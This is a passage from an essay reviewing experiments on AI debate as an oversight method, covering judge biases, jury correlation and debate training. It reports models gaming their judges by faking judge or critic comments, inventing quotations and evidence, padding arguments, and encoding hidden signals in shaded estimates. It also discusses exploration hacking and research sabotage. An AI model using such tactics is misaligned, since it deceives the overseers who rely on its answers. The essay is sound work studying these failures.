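*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives the clearest account of when debate helps a judge who has the same information as the debaters. The researchers used programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers a computer could check. One AI model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

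In this experiment, unlike most of the earlier ones, nobody had to defend an answer chosen by the experimenters. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic, so the comparison was fairer. The researchers scored judges from 0 to 100 on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. They also read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

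| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
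| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no reliable difference in the last two. (With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing was 7.3 points, which is probably a safer estimate.) In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two it was no better, even though the debater could solve more of the problems than the judge in every pairing.

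The judges also used the criticism differently. If a critic says that a program fails when the input list is empty, the judge can work through the program with an empty list to check. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges were more likely to report only that the critic disagreed. Socrates objected to the testimony of Polus's reputable Athenians for the same reason, since he could learn from it what they believed but found nothing in it to examine.

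Both conditions probably matter. A judge that checks everything gains nothing from a critic that sees no more than it does, and without checking anything, a judge cannot tell good criticism from bad. But the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two conditions, because the two pairings that failed one also failed the other. The researchers treat the explanation as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairings.

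In the three pairings where debate worked, the judge ended up within about 3 points of the critic's own score. The judge in effect relied on the critic's ability, and did not do much better than the critic would have done alone. The gains came largely from rejecting wrong solutions. Judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than under consultancy, without rejecting many more of the right ones.

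The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and further rounds changed almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues also found that three rounds were no better than one. But stopping early can lead to mistakes when the judge cannot see the story being debated. In Michael and colleagues' debates, a quarter of the mistaken verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A judge who can see the whole program may only need to know where to look, while a judge who cannot see the story depends on the second debater to supply the passage that the first left out.

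I think debate helps when one side can show the judge something that the judge would not have found alone but can check once it is pointed out, such as a genuine quotation or an input that makes a program fail. This would explain most of the pattern across these studies. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 28 points where they had verified quotations, and by 7 to 10 points on COVID-19 and the scientific topics, where they had to take more on trust, though the questions differed, so the comparison is rough. The explanation also fits the weak results for AI judges that could already answer the questions, or that were the same model as the debaters, whose arguments could add little new information.

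All this evidence comes from debates in which a liar had limited chance to improve. Khan and colleagues picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts, and the critics in the programming and puzzle debates were free to agree with a correct solution. None of the AI debaters could use the verdict in one debate to decide what to try in the next.

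## Winning the judge without answering the opponent

When Polus described the torture of a usurper and then laughed, Socrates pointed out that neither was a refutation. In an AI debate, the judge would have to recognize such moves. A debater rewarded for winning has an incentive to try whatever persuades the judge, including tactics the opponent cannot answer because they are not arguments.

### Rewriting one side

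*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment on four devices that might win over a judge without answering the opponent. The experiment used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both described the case, argued their side and then rebutted the other, using only facts from the story. Each of 369 people read one debate but not the story, and received an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

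In most of the debates, the experimenters had an AI model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of the devices. For anchoring, the model changed where information appeared, because people tend to stay close to what they hear first. In other rewrites, it inserted fallacies such as straw men and false dilemmas, or technical or legal jargon that added nothing. To make an argument longer, it gave an extra supporting reason.

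| Device | Shift towards the side using it, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No single device had a statistically significant effect, but across all devices, using one shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points. This figure is the average of a side's gain from using a device and its loss when its opponent uses one, so switching the device from one side to the other makes about twice as much difference. The side that spoke first won 67 per cent of the debates in which it used a device and 50 per cent of those in which its opponent did.

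The experimenters selected the jargon and fallacies they tested by their effect on AI models. Six models judged each rewritten debate, and it went into the experiment only if at least one of them moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise the experimenters generated another version. If AI models and people fall for similar things, the result therefore overstates the effect of ordinary jargon. But it may be closer to the effect a developer should worry about, since training also keeps whatever works on the judge.

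A more serious limitation is that the opponent's speeches stayed the same. The rebuttal replied to the original argument, so if the rewritten one contained a false dilemma, nobody pointed out the third possibility. AI debate relies on the opponent to point out such flaws. The experiment shows that these devices can work when nobody exposes them, even if the judge also hears the other side's case. To find out whether they still work when the opponent can expose them, the experimenters would have to let the opponent write a new rebuttal. The test of length has a further problem, because some people may have responded to the extra reason rather than the number of words.

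There is weak evidence that exposing the bias would help. About 30 per cent of the people who read a rewritten debate could say which side was biased. Of these, 48 per cent had voted for that side, compared with 63 per cent of the others. But readers answered the question about bias after voting, and people who have just voted against a side may be more likely to call it biased.

On average, the judges did little better than guessing. They chose the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The experimenters attribute the gap to speaking order. However, the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the first two may have been easier. The first speaker won about six debates in ten in both pairs of stories, which fits the experimenters' interpretation, but four stories are too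 few to settle the question.

### Better advocates

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how much the advocate matters when AI models decide legal cases. It used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models each wrote arguments for both sides of every case. AI judges then decided between arguments by two different advocates. There were 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different reasoning settings.

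Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half its cases if the advocate made no difference. Instead, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time.

These are not error rates, because the cases have no agreed right answer and courts want judges to listen. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle says that letting the parties argue would be pointless if a judge were not open to persuasion, but that a skilled advocate should not sway the judge away from the law and the facts. The stronger advocates may have won partly by making better legal points.

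To check, Suttle and Lillis made two of the advocates argue against themselves, giving only one version a summary of the arguments from the real case. That version won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, though with only 51 to 68 per cent of the wins, so legal substance had some effect. But when all the advocates had the real arguments, the stronger ones kept most of their lead, so much of that lead probably came from how they presented their points.

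Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments for the same side. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Both graduates and the AI judges ranked GPT-5.1 highest, but the AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o lowest and neither graduate did. The AI judges seem to have responded to something the graduates did not value, although two people who agree only slightly more often than chance are a poor standard of quality.

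The clearest sign of bad judging was the effect of order, since it makes no legal difference which party's argument comes first. In the debates between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, reversing the order changed between 11 and 58 per cent of verdicts, depending on the judge. The highest figure was for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which was also the *least* persuadable judge by the main measure. Yet when it heard only an argument against its first answer, it changed that answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 7 or 11 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on its settings. GPT-5-nano apparently could not tell strong arguments from weak ones when it heard both, rather than holding firmly to its own opinion. A developer who chose a judge for being hard to persuade might therefore get one that was close to guessing.

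AI judges also have biases, which differ between models. When one side made more separate points than the other, it won 55 to 59 per cent of the time before the Qwen3 judges, but 43 to 45 per cent of the time before Gemini 3 Pro. A debater could learn to make more points before the Qwen3 judges and fewer before Gemini 3 Pro.

Suttle also worries that persuadable judges favour people who can afford the best advocates. AI debate avoids this unfairness if both debaters are copies of the same model. But equal skill does not help the judge find the right answer if the devices are more useful to one side. Jargon may add little for a debater with the right answer, who can often point to evidence, but it may be the best option for a debater with the wrong one. Neither experiment tested this, because the detective debates never gave both sides a device and the legal cases had no known right answer.

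### The right verdict for slanted reasons

Colin used true statements to lead parents to a false conclusion about driving schools, and Birch's owner could have stopped him. Holland and colleagues describe a case in which the conclusion is true and nobody has a reason to object. One debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe and proves it with accurate evidence, but picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge gives the right verdict and also forms an opinion about who is to blame. The other debater gains nothing by disputing that opinion, because the verdict does not depend on it.

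Holland and colleagues measure, in bits, how much a judge could learn about a hidden question from the debate, beyond what the original question already revealed. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

Suppose some of the bridge's faults are rust and others are design errors, and any one of them proves that it is unsafe. A debater also knows whether the owner skipped inspections, which seemed as likely as not. The debater cites rust three times out of four if the owner skipped them, and a design error three times out of four if not. Someone who knows about this habit learns about 0.19 bits from one citation. After eleven independently chosen citations, all of them true and relevant, they could guess correctly about 97 per cent of the time whether the owner skipped inspections.

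Holland and colleagues proved a similar result for the protocol in the caffeine example. Alice loses there only if Bob objects to one of her estimates and that estimate is too far off. She can therefore shift every estimate slightly up if the answer to the hidden question is yes, and slightly down if it is no, while barely changing her chance of winning. The amount she reveals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, until she has revealed everything.

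With the protocol's published constants, however, the proof that Alice's chances barely change only covers shading of up to about 0.04 percentage points. The amount of information revealed grows with the square of the shading, so it would take about six million rounds to reveal one yes-or-no answer. No human judge would notice shading this small, but the measure counts information whether or not anyone picks it up. The theorem therefore seems more relevant to hidden signals that another AI system might read than to influencing a person.

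The measure also misses the most obvious way to mislead the judge about the bridge, which is to hint at neglect whether or not there was any. Such hints carry no information about whether there was neglect, so the debater scores zero. Holland and colleagues mention an alternative measure of how close the judge's beliefs come to those the debater wants. It would suit the bridge example better, but their theorems do not cover it.

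One partial remedy for the shading is to let Bob object to Alice's average error over a run of recent rounds as well as to a single estimate. Honest errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out, so over 100 rounds Bob can detect a steady lean about ten times smaller than he could in one round. Holland and colleagues proved that, with this check, a debater whose lean is large enough to detect wins at most one time in 150, and an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least three times in five.

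The judge has to do more work, because settling such an objection means checking every round in the run. Holland and colleagues say the check limits only the strategy they studied. A debater could presumably keep its average error near zero by deliberately raising some estimates and lowering others, in a pattern its intended reader knew. The check would also miss a debater that cited only the true facts about a bridge that favored one side, because none of its statements would be false.

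### Juries with different blind spots

*Judge hacking* means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a varied jury might make this harder, but that adding members will not help if all of them share a bias. They also think it is crucial how a jury performs on the worst claims a debater can lead it to. Debaters have some choice over which claim the jury finally decides, because in a recursive debate they keep splitting a claim into smaller ones.

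To see why the worst claims matter, suppose three judges decide by majority, and each always gets a fixed 30 per cent of claims wrong.

| The judges' blind spots | Claims that fool a majority |
|---|---|
| All the same | 30% |
| Unrelated to one another | 21.6% |
| No overlap | None |

On ordinary claims, three judges with unrelated blind spots do better together than three identical ones. But a debater who can steer the debate to any claim will beat both juries by choosing one that fools at least two members. Adding more judges with unrelated blind spots makes claims that fool a majority rarer and harder to find, but training is a good way to find them. Only a jury in which no two members share a blind spot is safe, even though each member is wrong as often as any other judge.

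Judges like that are hard to find among AI models. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether an answer is correct, and formed every possible jury of three from the best five. The best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 points better than the best single judge, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes. Choosing models whose mistakes differ might work better, but a developer would need to know which questions each model gets wrong, and would then have less need of a jury.

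*SLMJury* gives a formula for how much voting can help. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the jury's error is proportional to

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the judges always err together. By this formula, K correlated judges are worth only K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent ones:

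| Correlation between errors | Five judges are worth | A hundred judges are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.81 |
| 0.7 | 1.32 | 1.42 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The two highest correlations in the table are realistic for a jury made up of one model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked AI judges which of two answers was better and took several verdicts from each model. On one deliberately difficult set of questions, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

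Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of all their single-model juries. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while those that allowed for correlation were off by 0.8. On the same questions, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 per cent of the time alone, 47.5 per cent as a jury of three and 48.2 per cent as a jury of five. These small gains are weaker evidence that correlated errors waste votes, because voting does not help judges that are usually wrong. Five independent judges of that quality would have been right only 43 per cent of the time.

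Yang and colleagues also tried juries made up of different models, which again did worse than independent judges would have. So using several companies' models does not by itself produce a varied jury. People may differ from one another more than models do, but they share some weaknesses, and a jury of twelve people who are all impressed by jargon offers little protection against it. None of these AI juries was judging a debate, where an opponent who explained a mistake might correct several judges at once, or a persuasive liar might mislead them all.

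A developer can also change how the judge works. The simplest precaution is to hold each debate in both orders and reward neither side if the verdict changes, although with GPT-5-nano this would have discarded more than half the verdicts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* suggests borrowing checklists from courts and debating competitions, so that judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide. Among the people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. But they chose to do this themselves, and telling others to do it may not make them as accurate. A checklist also makes judges more alike, which reduces random disagreement but means they may all overlook anything it leaves out.

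Irving notes that both Anthropic's research agenda and UK AISI's outline of a safety argument for debate treat systematic human error as a weak point. One response that doesn't require better judges is the rule that lets Bob overwrite a small share of the judge's answers. To use it, Bob must be able to identify the questions on which the judge is unreliable. UK AISI points out that if the debaters have limited computing power, the rule can account only for sets of questions they can describe efficiently. That may be enough for some biases. "Claims that depend on this statistical method" is a short description, and if Alice has learned that the judge misunderstands the method, Bob, as a copy of the same model, has probably learned it too. He still cannot overwrite those answers if they exceed the share the rule allows.

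## What training on the judge's verdict teaches debaters

A single debate shows only what a debater happens to try, whereas training makes whatever the judge rewards a little more likely with each of thousands of updates. Suppose a model uses some trick in one answer out of a thousand, and the trick always fools the judge. Someone reading a few dozen debates will probably never see it. Khan and colleagues picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts, and a set of 16 would include the trick less than 2 per cent of the time. But if each update raises the odds of using the trick by 1 per cent, the model will use it in about 95 per cent of its answers after 1,000 updates.

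### Training with no opponent

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that fairly ordinary training can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They rewarded the first using software that imitated human ratings. They rewarded the second for passing the two simplest tests available, because they had noticed that people usually ran only two or three simple tests when checking programs. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each passage and ten for each program.

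Human approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the passage task, people accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before the model's training and 65 per cent afterwards. They were choosing between two answers and were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time after the training, which is worse than chance. The model had learned to invent evidence or pick it selectively. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the judges' tests while failing on other inputs.

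The judges had three minutes, which is too little time to read a passage of several thousand words. More time would presumably have helped them, but a developer who needs ratings for millions of outputs will also be short of time.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which persuasion was the explicit aim. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK talked to AI models about political issues. In one experiment, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 drafts. This is a milder intervention than training the chatbot itself, which they left unchanged. With two Llama models, selecting replies this way moved people's opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate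 claims by 2.2 percentage points.

Lying does not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The persuasive models tended to make a lot of factual claims, and got more of them wrong. When told to concentrate on information, one version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Rewarding a model for persuasion gives it no incentive to check its claims, but having to debate an opponent might.

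### Adding a critic

The first experiments in training debaters used stories that the judge could not read. In 2023 Anthropic described a design that also trained the judge, on questions with known answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that consultancy produced no such improvement. But better debaters may just have chosen better quotations from the hidden story, and the experimenters told half of the debaters to defend the wrong answer.

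Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, changed both of these features. One model, about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. Alice chose her own answers, and the judge could see the whole problem. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and stayed the same throughout. It could solve about 67 per cent of the problems by itself. Alice's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon overtook it.

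The judge read Alice's solution and Bob's criticism, then voted eight times on whether her final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor and Bob's was the rest, before penalties for things like excessive length. Six votes for Alice, for example, gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but did not use them in this training. For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob, and also trained her directly on the true answers to see roughly how well she could do with perfect marking.

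Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge also became worse at telling her right answers from her wrong ones, although the judge itself had not changed. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. An invented example with 100 solutions, 70 of them right, shows how this can happen:

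| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 63 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.61 | 0.15 |

In this example, Alice solves no more problems than before but collects about a third more reward.

The real Alice did it partly by inserting fake comments from the judge or from Bob. By 30 per cent of the way through training, she was doing this in about 90 per cent of her solutions. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

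Such tricks also carry over easily to new problems. A model trained on true answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones, but the difference was much smaller for a model trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, whereas a particular mathematical skill helps with only some questions.

When Bob took part, Alice still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she did not develop the impersonation habit. The judge kept checking solutions step by step and stayed about as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones for much longer.

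### Two percentage points

The highest accuracy on new problems was as follows:

| What Alice trained on | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict, with a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Perfect marking beat the judge alone by 4.7 points (77.3 − 72.6). Adding Bob closed 2.1 points of that gap (74.7 − 72.6), which is the 45 per cent that Kenton and colleagues report. That percentage is very uncertain, because the published margins of error, taken at face value, are consistent with anything from about 17 to 79 per cent. Those margins are probably too narrow, since the researchers treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The figure for true answers also comes from a single run.

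How accuracy changed after the peak matters more than the peak itself, because the researchers needed the true answers to find the peak. A developer without those answers would not know when to stop training, and without a critic would probably continue while accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training and then held.

Some of this protection may come from slower training. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter. Only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Both factors gave her less opportunity to learn tricks at each step. The long plateau suggests that a decline would have had time to appear, but a run without Bob at the same reduced rate would be a better check.

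### The critic learns tricks too

In preliminary runs with no word limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Alice can solve most of these problems, so Bob was presumably winning against many correct solutions.

Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising Bob for exceeding a word limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Even at 150 words he became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. The limit also has a drawback, because a subtle mistake in a proof may take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers think debate training will lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way.

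In most runs, Bob's instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a Bob instructed to attack. He conceded less because he would get almost no reward for confirming a correct answer, and about three quarters of Alice's answers were correct at the peak. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones.

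The researchers also trained Bob separately, using the true answers. When they rewarded him for saying correctly whether a solution was right, he learned to do it reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. So the main obstacle was probably the judge rather than Bob's mathematical ability.

Another experiment used a weaker judge, with its private reasoning turned off and its replies limited to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffing. He made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy close to what it had been with the normal judge, but her replies were full of capital letters and accusations. These results are more encouraging about debate as a way to train a solver than about the arguments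 it teaches.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also on mathematics and with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, who compare the two experiments, the solver's accuracy increased there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and this hacking got worse during training.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge initially accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. The critic then learns to attack every answer so fiercely that the judge accepts only 30 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If 70 per cent of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 81 to 48 per cent. But a right answer is still three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training continues to reward the solver for getting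 the mathematics right.

A developer who wants only the solutions might accept this, but it would be a bad outcome for anyone who wants to use the critic's objections or trust the verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind think the experiments differ mainly in how much the models had left to learn. The model Wells and colleagues used could already solve and judge most of their easier problems, and Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells's team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). If a model has little mathematics left to learn, more of the reward it can still gain will come from persuasion.

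This explanation is plausible, but it cannot be the whole one. The DeepMind critic also bluffed when the judge was weak, on problems that were still hard for the model, and it won simply by writing more when there was no word limit. So the judge's strength and the critic's word limit probably matter too. Measuring how much each matters would require a single experiment that varies one factor at a time.

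### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried in 2026 to separate the effect of having a critic from the effect of improving it. It did not train any models. For each question, one model wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, which comes to more than 50,000 pieces of text. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a player drew n drafts from its pool at random and used the one that did best with the judge. If a pool has N drafts, ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of using the draft with rank r is

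(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The best of 50 drafts therefore has a 2 per cent chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18 per cent chance when n is 10. The researchers could raise n for only one player to see whose improvement mattered.

The 28 questions were programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge preferred reduced accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this effect, but also selecting the critic's best drafts made almost no further difference.

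This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn went no better than runs without a critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. The two results could both be right, because a critic that never changes has fixed weaknesses, and a long training run may find them when a choice among 10 or 20 drafts does not. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot show whether a trick learned on one question spreads to others, and that its results do not rule out a small benefit from improving the critic.

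Improving the critic did help on some programming problems, usually because a better criticism included an input on which the program failed. One program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from its centre. The critic tested a star with two arms, which is three points in a row with the start in the middle. It said the right answer was 4, whereas the program gave 6, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero.

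The critic was right that the program was wrong, but its own answer was wrong too. The correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end, and reaching the other end from there takes four more steps on average. Arcadia Alignment presents this criticism as a success, and the judge's verdict was correct, but training on that verdict would have rewarded a false calculation.

### From a good reward to an honest system

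Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate training. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs imagines a company that has an AI agent, somewhat more capable than people, do AI research in an offline data centre. The main worry they examine is that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Their argument has four steps:

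1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. When both debaters play that well, nearly all of the agent's answers are correct.
3. The agent goes on answering this way in use, because training continues there.
4. The few remaining errors cannot add up to serious harm.

The first step fails if the model avoids some winning arguments so that training will not reinforce them, a behavior researchers call *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

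The DeepMind experiment provides a little evidence about the first step. Kenton and colleagues had versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training play each other, and found that neither improved consistently after about 40 per cent of the run. So training had more or less settled, but not necessarily on the best play. The same model reached 77.3 per cent when trained on true answers, so it was capable of better solutions.

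They also told Alice to give wrong answers, and training soon led her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers call the test relatively mild. A model that follows an instruction until training stops rewarding it for doing so is different from one that hides its abilities to protect a goal of its own.

The second step requires a debate format that defeats obfuscated arguments, and a judge without serious systematic errors. The DeepMind results with the word limit support part of this for mathematics. Without the limit, Bob did best by writing at length, so this step depends heavily on the exact rules. The experiment hardly tests obfuscated arguments, since each exchange was short and did not break a large claim into smaller ones. It also provides no evidence about human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also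 makes only modest claims for its own experiments, which test only whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal.

None of the training experiments tests the last two steps. To illustrate them, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before the company resets it, 1 per cent of them are bad, and effective sabotage takes 30 bad actions. On average 10 will be bad, and if errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. But a systematic error by the judge would break that independence. Also, about 25 per cent of answers in the DeepMind experiment were still wrong at the peak, though the problems were hard and most of the wrong answers were presumably honest mistakes.

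Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques and expect getting good human judgements to be one of the hardest parts. They define honesty as giving correct answers, and the agent in their safety case is the model that plays both sides during training. In the DeepMind experiment, the model became more accurate as Alice, and the 74.7 per cent figure measures only Alice's answers. As Bob, the same model learned to attack solutions that its instructions told it to confirm.
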